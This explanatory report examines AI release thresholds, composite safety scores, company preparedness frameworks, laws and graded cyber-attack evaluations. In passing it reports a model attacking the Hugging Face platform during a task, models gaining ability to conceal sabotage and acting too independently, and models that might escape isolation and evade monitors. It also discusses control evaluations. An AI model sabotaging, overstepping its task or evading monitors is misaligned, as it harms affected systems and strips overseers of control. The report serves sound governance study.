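# Composite safety scores and release thresholds: should partial progress count toward deploying an AI system?

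## Safety scores, thresholds and the decision to release

AI developers test their models for safety before releasing them. Many of the tests produce a number on a scale, such as 93 refusals out of 100 dangerous requests or 12 of 40 hacking exercises completed. Release rules, however, usually set a threshold that a model either meets or misses. If a rule requires 95 refusals, a model with 93 misses the threshold, and so does a model with 20. Developers and regulators have to settle whether the difference between 93 and 20 should affect the decision to release. This question is more acute when a developer combines many tests into a single safety score.

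The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by a large international group of researchers, notes that companies and governments already rely on these tests in part for highly consequential release decisions. The report uses "model" to mean the trained program itself and "system" to mean the model plus whatever surrounds it, such as a chat interface or a content filter. The distinction matters because some protections are inside the model and others are around it.

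### What safety tests measure

The review's glossary defines an evaluation as a systematic assessment of the performance, capabilities, vulnerability or potential impacts of a model or system, before or after deployment. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) uses a term closer to the subject of this report, "safety assessment", for any method of measuring or estimating how safe an AI system is. Both definitions cover tests of three different things: what a system can do, what it tends to do, and how well its safeguards hold.

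*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes capability tests as measuring what a system can and cannot do. Safety testers focus on dangerous abilities. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, lists offensive hacking, help with chemical or biological weapons, deception and the evasion of human oversight among them. Testers may give the model exam questions or run an uplift study, which compares people who have the model's help with people who have only the internet. According to Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, a news article from early 2025, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% in September 2024 at fixing errors in laboratory instructions, compared with about 79% for human experts with internet access. Safety teams treat a high score on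 such a test as a warning, though the same ability may be useful to biologists.

Behaviour tests look at what a system tends to do when nobody forces it either way. Researchers call these tendencies propensities, and the European Commission's list includes making things up, discriminating, disregarding the law and resisting changes to the system's goals. A system's performance can depend on both its abilities and its propensities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a system with strong communication skills and little inclination to manipulate, which is less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks than its skills alone would suggest. The paper's predictions of performance improved when they included propensities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda by scientists from several countries, says that judging how likely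 a capability is to cause harm requires assessing the system's propensity to use it.

A safeguard is a measure that lowers the chance of harm, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its answers, monitoring its users or restricting who has access. Safeguard tests are attempts to defeat these measures. Usually a "red team" of people acting as attackers looks for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules. Control evaluations test whether the safeguards would hold even if the model itself were trying to get past them. In the Transformer article, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which develops control evaluations, compared them to security at a bank, which expects a few dishonest tellers and makes it hard for them to steal.

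The three kinds of test overlap somewhat. A refusal rate, for instance, describes a tendency of the model but also measures a safeguard, since developers train models to refuse. Still, the tests support different arguments for release. For some years the simplest argument, that a model that cannot do anything dangerous needs little protection, was enough. Shlegeris predicted in early 2025 that such arguments would fail within a year, and he seems to have been roughly right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that during 2025 several developers saw early warning alerts in new models, or could not rule out that further testing would show the models had crossed dangerous capability levels. When developers can't show that a model lacks dangerous capabilities, the case for release has to rest on behaviour and safeguards. Partial progress has therefore become a practical problem,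 because results in these areas are seldom all or nothing. A filter might stop most attacks, for example, or a model might be honest most of the time.

Even a good safety score calls for some caution, because the testers may have missed a fault. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

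### Scores, bars and gates

A handful of terms recur in any discussion of release rules.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Graded score | A result on a scale, so that improvement shows even when a model misses the threshold | One model refuses 88 of 100 dangerous requests and its successor refuses 93. |
| Partial credit | Weight that a score or a decision gives to improvement short of the threshold | A reviewer counts the rise from 88 to 93 in the successor's favour, although the rule demands 95. |
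| Composite score | One number calculated from several separate measures | A developer averages results for refusals, honesty and privacy into one safety grade. |
| Compensation | The property of a composite by which a good result on one measure offsets a bad result on another | Near-perfect honesty lifts the average enough to make up for poor privacy. |
| Release threshold, or bar | A condition, fixed in advance, that a system must meet before its developer deploys it in a stated way | A developer will open a model to the public only if it refuses at least 95 of 100 dangerous requests. |
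| Gate | A single required condition whose failure blocks release whatever the other results are | One disclosed password during testing stops the release, however well the model did elsewhere. |
| Residual risk | The risk that remains after the developer applies safeguards | With the filters switched on, a persistent attacker still gets a dangerous answer once in several thousand attempts. |

The definition of a threshold includes the words "in advance" because a threshold adjusted to fit the results no longer tests them. CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, explains that under the EU code, developers choose their own level of acceptable risk, but fixing the criteria beforehand keeps them from adjusting their tolerance just before a deployment decision.

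A manager with thirty test results, several of them contradictory, would like one number, and a composite score provides it. *FUSE* (2026), which proposes a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, notes that existing work tends to cover a single capability or to report independent measurements that cannot be combined into one profile. The drawback of a composite is compensation, since good results in some areas can offset a serious failure in another. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) calls the averaging away of a non-negotiable defect the most dangerous failure of composite scoring. Its own readiness score therefore includes "hard blocks", which are gates, in the sense used above, placed on top of the composite. A critical safety failure, for instance, caps the score and prevents a positive verdict even where the total would otherwise be acceptable.

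The same set of tests can produce both a graded score and a pass/fail result. A short program in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), written for safety-critical systems that learn by trial and error, checks seven conditions, including a safety violation rate of at most 1% and a human intervention rate of at most 10%. It returns a "hard pass", which is true only if all seven conditions hold, and a "soft score", which is the share of conditions that hold. A system that fails one condition gets a soft score of 0.86 and no pass. But the soft score ignores how far a system misses a condition, so a violation rate of 1.1% lowers the score as much as a rate of 50%.

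*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), separates mandatory release gates from diagnostic metrics, which help engineers find faults but need not block a release. It gives the rule of thumb that many teams tolerate catastrophic outcomes in fewer than 0.1% of high-risk test scenarios. For privacy, it recommends strict caps on leaks of passwords and other secrets, and graded treatment of minor exposures. Deciding where to allow partial credit by the severity of the harm is more useful than a general preference for graded scores or pass/fail thresholds.

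### Thresholds that point in opposite directions

The word "threshold" can confuse newcomers because reaching one may be bad or good news. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. A threshold for safeguards or behaviour is a standard that permits release once it is met.

Release policies often tie a capability threshold to required safeguards. A September 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, calls such rules if-then commitments, meaning that if a model has capability X, then protections Y must be in place. In its example, the capability is advising a malicious person so well that he would have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may deploy a model with that capability only where a determined attacker would reliably fail to get such advice from it, and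 must store the model where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it. A developer who cannot meet these conditions should wait. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that nine of the twelve company policies that existed in December 2025 included capability thresholds, and nine included conditions for halting deployment.

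A model nine-tenths of the way to a capability threshold is nearly dangerous, while safeguards nine-tenths of the way to theirs are nearly good enough. An average of the two kinds of result is therefore meaningless unless it reverses one of the scales.

Test results just short of a dangerous-capability threshold already count against release. The Carnegie Endowment primer recommends a buffer, so that protections are required once tests suggest that a dangerous ability is near, before there is proof that it is present. Developers who could not rule out dangerous capabilities in 2025 applied heightened safeguards as a precaution. The European Commission's chapter asks for a safety margin that allows for weak testing, later gains in capability and safeguards that attackers get around. Whether improvement short of a safeguard threshold should ever count in favour of release is a separate question.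 The precautionary reasoning does not carry over to it, because uncertainty that justifies treating a nearly dangerous model as dangerous hardly justifies treating nearly adequate safeguards as adequate.

### The choices open to a developer

A test may have only two outcomes, but the decision that follows has at least four:

- No release: the developer withholds the model and goes on working on it, or abandons it.
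- Internal use: the developer's own staff run the model, and nobody outside has access.
- Restricted release: the developer deploys to fewer users, or with fewer functions, than in a general release.
- General release: anyone may use the model, through an online service or by downloading it.

Outsiders can find it hard to tell internal use from no release. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 covers an unreleased model called "Model 2", which scored 62.8% on a test of substituting for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. The commentator thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, offered several plausible reasons for holding it back, including that it is specialised for internal tasks and that it is too dangerous to release. These are guesses, but they show that non-release alone reveals little about why a model was withheld.

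A developer can restrict a release in many ways, for example by admitting only vetted users or by expanding access gradually as evidence comes in. General releases also differ in how much control the developer keeps. If the developer runs the model on its own computers, it can still change the filters or withdraw access. Publishing the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, gives up most of that control, because anyone who holds the weights may be able to undo the refusal training.

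This range of choices makes the difference between passing and failing less sharp. Each release threshold applies to a particular kind of deployment, so a model can miss the bar for general release but meet a different bar for restricted release. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* uses graded verdicts, from "blocked" to "not ready", "ready with caveats" and "ready", where the caveats can be monitoring, restrictions or repairs. Partial progress could then affect how widely a developer releases a model, but the model would still have to meet every bar that applies to that release.

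### Measuring, reporting and deciding

People who ask whether partial progress should count are often asking three questions at once: whether developers should measure it, whether they should report it, and whether it should change the decision to release.

There is a strong case for measuring partial progress, because engineers who see only "fail" after every attempt cannot tell a useful repair from a useless one. But a measure that helps engineers make repairs is not automatically suitable for deciding on release. *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents* (2026), which offers a method for testing AI agents that analyse business data, states that its scores support engineering and review decisions and are not a release policy. It recommends that domain experts grade a sample of the same runs and compare their judgements with the automated scores before those scores are used to block or approve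 a deployment.

*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), which covers robots and other machines controlled by AI, recommends recording the distance to each threshold, with its uncertainty, and reporting each distance separately. It describes a system that still meets both of its release criteria but has moved closer to the threshold on each since release. Reporting only a "pass" would hide this decline. Although the scheme reports distances, it permits release only if all the criteria are met together.

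Anthropic kept the steps separate in February 2026 in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a document reporting the model's test results and safeguards at release. The company found a low overall rate of misaligned behaviour, comparable to that of the previous model, but also some increases, for instance in the ability to conceal sabotage and in acting too independently when operating a computer. It measured and published these increases, judged that none had reached a level that affected its deployment assessment, and released the model. A developer that disregards small deteriorations below a threshold when deciding on release needs a reason to give more weight to small improvements that are also below a threshold.

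Outsiders can rarely tell how much weight a developer gave to meeting a threshold and how much to partial progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds no established way to validate a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable before the model is released. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, which compares companies and is published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, finds that the companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and clear decision-making authority. If a developer fixed no number beforehand, readers of the published results cannot know whether it released the model because the model met a set standard or because the progress seemed encouraging.

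A hypothetical developer tests a model on four safety measures, each scored from 0 to 100 where higher is safer, and sets a threshold of 80. The model scores 98, 96, 95 and 40. Its average is 82, which is above the threshold, but its lowest score is half the threshold.

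## What current release rules say about a missed threshold

A developer that relied on this average would release the model. Under OpenAI's and Google's published rules, staff instead compare the model's dangerous abilities with capability thresholds. If the model reaches one, people at the company judge whether the safeguards lower the risk enough for release. A model that stays below every capability threshold is normally released without that judgement. Both companies describe their capability thresholds in some detail but are much vaguer about how good the safeguards must be. Improvement that falls short of a bar can affect the decision mainly through the judgement about safeguards.

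### OpenAI's four grades of 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set up a scale of four grades, from low to critical, for each of four dangers: hacking, persuasion, the model's ability to act on its own, and help with chemical, biological, nuclear or radiological weapons. OpenAI would deploy a model only if it scored "medium" or below with its safeguards in place, and would go on developing it only if it scored "high" or below. For hacking, the scale worked like this:

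| Grade with safeguards | Example of what the model can do | Deployment | Further development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Helps attackers only with tasks that need no programming, such as translation | Yes | Yes |
| Medium | More than halves the time that attackers need for key tasks | Yes | Yes |
| High | Finds valuable flaws in well-defended targets and shows how to exploit them, without human help | No | Yes |
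| Critical | Plans and carries out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from a general instruction | No | No |

An improvement could count even when a model still missed the threshold for release. If safeguards lowered a model's risk grade from critical to high, OpenAI could not deploy it but could continue to work on it. An improvement within a single grade did not change what OpenAI could do with the model. OpenAI admitted that its estimates of the boundaries between grades were speculative.

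OpenAI also decided that its procedural commitments would apply as soon as the danger rose in any one area, because abilities in different areas may grow at different rates. A harmless result for persuasion therefore does not offset a dangerous one for biology.

OpenAI planned to find the grade with safeguards by giving the same tests to two versions of a model, one with safeguards and one without, and entering both results on a scorecard. The scorecard would show how much of the model's safety depended on safeguards that might fail. But the result with safeguards can be misleading, because a model that refuses questions about weapons will do badly on a weapons exam even though an attacker with a working jailbreak may still get the answers. In its revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI called this way of testing safeguards flawed and turned to assessing each safeguard separately.

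### Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" risk

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels, High and Critical, instead of four, because OpenAI did not use the low and medium levels in practice. A model with High capability could significantly amplify existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model with Critical capability could open up unprecedented routes to such harm.

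OpenAI may deploy a model it rates High only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. This is a threshold in form, since safeguards are either sufficient or not, but OpenAI gives no failure rate or other figure at which they become sufficient. Its staff choose how to measure each safeguard and set an "efficacy threshold" for it, then compile the results in a Safeguards Report with an assessment of the residual risk. The framework lists evidence they might use, such as how many resources a red team needed to break through the safeguards, how reliably monitors catch misuse and how fast staff fix a known jailbreak.

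The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, reads the report. If it is confident that the safeguards are sufficient, it recommends deployment. It can also ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose either stronger ones or different conditions of deployment. Partial progress counts most openly when the group proposes different conditions, because OpenAI includes vetted access and gradual expansion among its possible safeguards. The group must still find the risk of the narrower release sufficiently low.

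The group only advises, and the company's leaders appoint its members. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision, accepts any residual risk and can act without the group's participation. In practice, the same person decides whether the model's safeguards are sufficient and whether to release it, though the board can reverse a decision. An executive impressed by recent improvement could treat it as enough without formally breaking the rule.

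OpenAI leaves room for judgement about capabilities too. It sets "indicative thresholds" in advance for its automated tests, but the advisory group considers all available evidence before deciding whether a model has reached High. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, since users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. This discretion can favour caution, because the group may ask for deeper tests of a model whose scores look reassuring.

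Outsiders can check some of the reasoning behind OpenAI's deployment decisions, because the company has committed to publishing its test results and its reasons for deployment with each major release, though it may redact or summarise them. OpenAI announced the new version of its framework in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), where it promised to continue publishing its findings with each frontier model, its term for its most advanced models.

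AI Lab Watch's commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praised the 2025 version's clearer structure but objected that OpenAI generally does not state what level of assurance the safeguards must provide, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". The objection seems right for release decisions. If OpenAI does not state how certain it must be that a safeguard works, outsiders cannot tell whether the safeguard has met the standard or only improved.

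The rule for Critical models is much tougher. OpenAI must stop developing them further until it has specified which safeguards would be sufficient, so partial progress on safeguards does not count. In August 2026, the company reported that Astra, a model it was then preparing, might have reached the Critical level for hacking. It paused work on Astra until that work met stricter security controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

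That month OpenAI also announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that mostly dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In mid-November, Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* still described OpenAI's testing as taking place under the framework.

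### A review at every stage

Since the summer of 2026, OpenAI has added checks that begin long before release. They followed a July incident in which one of its models attacked the Hugging Face platform while trying to complete a task. That September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error).

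Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers have long used them in safety-critical industries. In a safety case, a fall in a model's failure rate from 10% to 5% is useful evidence, but the developer must still explain why 5% is acceptable for this use. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

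The September guidelines give individuals more power to say no than the release rules do. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, a colleague looks for holes in the safety case and writes a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the training run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.

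The automatic pause is a strict gate, because good results elsewhere cannot keep the run going. The vetoes work similarly, since one leader's refusal prevails even if the other two approve. But both apply to training. Under the 2025 framework, the chief executive or a designated person still decides whether to release a model, subject to the board.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into three stages: research in isolated environments, internal deployment to the company's own staff, and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before it advances to the next stage. Partial progress can therefore qualify a model for use by employees even if it isn't ready for the public. Internal use has its own dangers, however, because models at that stage can reach more of the internet, company messages, code and infrastructure, according to IT之家's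 *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the same post.

At each stage, OpenAI asks whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. During training, when staff are less certain that a model will behave as intended, they rely more on isolation and monitoring. After deployment, the model's own behaviour matters more. OpenAI therefore lets strong protection of one kind compensate for weak protection of another.

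This form of compensation is easier to defend than averaging honesty with privacy. Isolation and monitoring both reduce the chance of the same harm, so one may stop what the other misses, whereas good privacy does nothing to prevent a dishonest answer. But the argument holds only if the two safeguards don't fail together, and a model that can escape its isolated environment may also be able to avoid the monitors. OpenAI concluded from the July incident that developers should not rely on isolation alone.

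Under the 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group assesses every deployment that the framework covers. In the November post, however, OpenAI writes only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. This wording leaves open whether a model could advance without the group's opinion, though a blog post is not a full statement of procedure.

### What Google accepts

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) has two kinds of capability threshold. At a Critical Capability Level, a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A Tracked Capability Level is lower and covers risks that Google calls significant. Google introduced the tracked levels in this version and applies safeguards and acceptability tests to them "proportionately". For example, a model at a critical level needs a safety case, while a model at a tracked level needs only an assessment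 of the residual risk. The framework can therefore impose requirements, though lighter ones, before a model reaches a critical level.

Google also sets alert thresholds, which warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff examine how close it is to the critical level and prepare a response. Usually they add safeguards, but if they find that the risk is still acceptable and the model is far from the critical level, they may move the alert threshold instead. This can be sensible, because a test may turn out to be a poor sign of danger, but outsiders would need to see the reasons to trust that the criteria weren't changed to suit the result.

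A model that reaches neither kind of level counts as acceptable. If a model has reached a level for misuse, Google releases it only after judging that safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable. It considers how effective the safeguards are, how widely it will deploy the model, how often related harms have occurred and how severe they were, and what other public models already offer. Google does not assign a number to any of these factors. Improving a safeguard so that it stops 95% of attacks instead of 90% can count in favour of release, and so can planning to release the model to fewer people.

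Google says that assessments will often involve subjective analysis because the science is young. It also wants safeguards to be proportionate to the expected impact of a model's risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation". A model's benefits could therefore influence how much protection counts as enough. Partial progress then counts for more than under a rule that considers only harm, because a reviewer may find that the remaining gap is small compared with the model's benefits.

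Google's security rules, which protect a model's weights from theft, recommend a level of security for models that reach a critical level. The rules explicitly allow the company to go ahead with less protection if it "otherwise" finds that protection adequate, for instance because it matches what others apply to similar models. Google can also go ahead if it decides that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

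Google may skip the full capability assessment for small releases, such as one to a few trusted testers, but only if the responsible internal body finds the residual risk acceptable. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of the companies' 2025 policies on the forum LessWrong, quotes an earlier Google rule on who approves the response to an alert. The rule listed three internal councils, including the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, but joined them with "and/or", so it was unclear which of them had to agree.

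### Different duties for the same ability

Whether a model has missed a threshold also depends on which company set it. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) compared how three companies define dangerous hacking ability. OpenAI's High level depends on what the model can do, such as automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The September 2025 version of Google's threshold depended on how much severe harm the model would add. The same ability could therefore reach OpenAI's level, which requires strong safeguards before release, without reaching Google's.

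Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, dated February 2026, has no threshold for hacking. In version 2.2, the company wrote that hacking ability might pose serious risks, but that the exact threshold and safeguards were not yet clear. As Anterola and colleagues point out, it then dropped the category without settling the question. Anthropic still tests for hacking ability, but the policy does not commit it to stronger safeguards at any particular result. A model therefore cannot miss a threshold in this area, and someone has to weigh each test result as evidence.

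The paper proposes a common minimum based on expected harm. For each type of attack, the calculation is:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

Anterola and colleagues estimate the harm a model adds by comparing expected harm with and without it. To use invented figures, suppose that without AI, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $20 million. If a publicly available model raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, the expected harm rises to $45 million, so the model adds $25 million. The paper then adjusts the added harm for the type of release. If restricting the model to vetted users cut the added harm to a fifth, it would be $5 million. For published weights, over which the developer has little control, the adjustment can increase the estimate.

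In this calculation, every improvement in a safeguard has some value, because harm falls gradually as attacks become rarer or less successful. A release threshold based on this calculation would be the most added harm that society or a company is willing to tolerate, and a model just above that limit would be only slightly worse than one just below it.

The numbers needed for this calculation are hard to find. Anterola and colleagues describe their values for hacking as illustrative, and they found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support a numerical minimum. They also say that the calculation should inform where companies set thresholds but does not determine release decisions.

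### How much the frameworks commit companies to

Vague standards are common across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall with known methods.

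These totals are composite scores, so the result on a single subject is more useful for understanding missed thresholds. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance, the most risk they are prepared to accept. Stelling and colleagues found that companies often use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions for them.

Ideally, according to the study, a company would set two linked thresholds. If a measure of danger reaches a certain level, a measure of the safeguards must reach a corresponding level, and the company should be able to show why this pairing keeps the residual risk within its stated tolerance. If the safeguards can't reach their level, the company should pause development or deployment. Under such a rule, a developer could report exactly how far a model fell short, and there would be little doubt that partial progress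 was not enough for release.

METR found conditions for halting in company policies, but Stelling and colleagues report that most of the twelve companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development. They also report that it is unclear who makes the final decision or can veto it. Only Anthropic described in detail a position resembling an executive risk officer, and seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors.

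The study is limited because it scored what companies had written, which may be better or worse than what they do, and checked for the presence of a commitment more than its quality. It acknowledges that low scores may be natural in a young field and that flexible wording may be a practical response to technical uncertainty. A company that cannot yet measure a risk well would gain little from inventing an exact limit for it, but it could write down who decides and what evidence that person must have without waiting for better tests.

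### What the law adds

Lawmakers have so far relied more on these company frameworks than on release thresholds of their own. As Stelling and colleagues explain, California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they manage risk, including risk from models they use internally. The law allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, but it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation.

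According to Anterola and colleagues, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require companies to mitigate catastrophic risks, which the statutes define as risks of contributing materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. These figures are far lower than the thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. They set how severe a harm must be before the duties apply, not a score that a model must reach before release.

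A developer can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing the EU code, which requires it to submit its framework to the EU's AI Office. The developer still decides what level of risk is acceptable.

OpenAI has turned these requirements into company rules in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to cover both the Californian law and the EU code. The company describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The new document sets three tiers of danger each for hacking, weapons and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. For hacking, the upper two tiers closely follow the High and Critical levels of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI describes most of the tiers for loss of control as exploratory, and its approach to harmful manipulation is still at an early stage.

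OpenAI's example of a safety margin is its precaution, described earlier, of treating a model as having crossed a capability threshold when the company cannot rule this out. This precaution does not determine how good the safeguards must be.

Under OpenAI's rule, the company will not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk. It also commits to documenting why it considers the risk acceptable and what foreseeable changes could invalidate that justification. Releasing a model in breach of the rule could in principle expose OpenAI to a fine in California. But OpenAI gives no figure for an acceptable level of risk, so a regulator would find it hard to prove that a model with improved but still imperfect safeguards had exceeded it.

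## How partial credit is measured on a single test, and what it says about risk

Even a regulator with a figure for acceptable risk would have to work out how much risk a test result represents. That depends on how the testers graded the result and on how failures of that kind cause harm. A model that refuses 93 of 100 dangerous requests is not necessarily 93% safe, and a model that completes half of a simulated attack would not necessarily do half the damage.

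### Rates, steps and severity

The simplest graded result is a success rate, which testers measure by giving a model many tasks, or the same task many times. Repetition matters because a model may behave differently each time it gets the same instructions. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) run each task several times and calculate its success rate, p, and a consistency score, (2p − 1)². The consistency score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at the task and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

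An agent that always completes the same five of its ten tasks has the same 50% average as one that completes each of the ten half the time, but the first has a consistency score of 1 and the second has a score of 0. A developer could restrict the first agent to the five tasks it can do, but could not safely leave the second to do any of the ten.

For long tasks, testers can also record how far the model gets. ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model earns credit for each stage of turning a flaw into an attack, from causing a crash to running any code the attacker likes. When CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, and its British counterpart evaluated the Chinese model Kimi K3, the model scored 32% but never reached the final stage, which is the most dangerous. The leading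 models reached that stage for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

Severity scales grade the failures themselves. Rabanser and colleagues weight each violation at 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high severity. They calculate risk as the share of tasks with a violation multiplied by the average severity. If an agent breaks a rule in 4% of tasks and the average severity is 0.5, its risk is 0.02, and halving either number would halve that risk.

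The choice of weights decides which changes count as improvements. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) test how chatbots respond to teenagers in distress, using weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 1 for increasingly severe failures, based on expert opinion. If a developer replaced one severe failure with six mild ones, the total would fall from 1 to 0.6 on this scale, but rise from 1 to 1.5 on a scale that gives mild failures a weight of 0.25. Yu and colleagues also reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels.

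### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it has 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, a post from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. These are its results beside those of three other models:

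| Model | Released or announced | Average steps | Full completions | Average steps in unfinished runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 11 | 0 of 10 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 | About 15 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 | About 18 |

The last column is calculated from the other two results. Mythos Preview completed about 220 steps in its ten runs. The three finished runs account for 96 of them, which leaves 124 for the other seven, or about 18 each.

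Before April 2026, every model's completion rate on this test was zero, but the step counts showed that models were getting closer to completing a full attack. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, which puts Opus 4.5 at roughly step 11. Opus 4.6, released three months later, averaged 16 steps. AISI also found that models got further when it let them process more text, with no sign of levelling off at the limit it had set.

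But the average number of steps completed is a poor guide to how close a model is to finishing. Kimi K3 averaged only one step more than Opus 4.6, yet it finished once, and its unfinished runs went no further than those of Opus 4.6. The steps also differ in difficulty, and the score depends on how testers group them. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) scores the same attack by nine milestones, so completing half the steps may not earn half the credit.

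A model that stalls leaves the later steps untested. Mythos Preview at first failed a second AISI simulation, an attack on an industrial control system, because it got stuck in the ordinary office network before reaching the controls. AISI therefore could not conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model finished that simulation in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. Step counts also do not show whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for one particular step or because it cannot sustain a long plan.

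Partial scores also depend on how much help the testers give. In *RangeFactory* (2026), a study with more than a thousand simulated networks, Kimi K3 reached the final objective in 15.4% of runs when it had the least information. When the testers told it which services to attack and which known flaws those services had, it succeeded in 55.7% of runs. A model that falls short in one set-up may therefore succeed in another.

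AISI has since built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger defences and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes two OpenAI models that succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Speed still distinguishes the two Astra models now that their success rates are the same. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

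### Accidents and how often they arise

A graded score is easiest to translate into harm when failures are independent accidents. Suppose an assistant handles a million requests a month and deletes the wrong file in 2 of every 1,000, destroying 2,000 files. A new version that makes the mistake in 1 of every 1,000 destroys 1,000 files, so the harm falls by half. If the developer's threshold is 1 in 2,000, the new version still doesn't meet it, but users are much better off than before.

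This calculation requires a failure rate for the requests that people actually make, and a test may contain a very different mix. Yu and colleagues suggest a simple correction:

estimated exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests in that category

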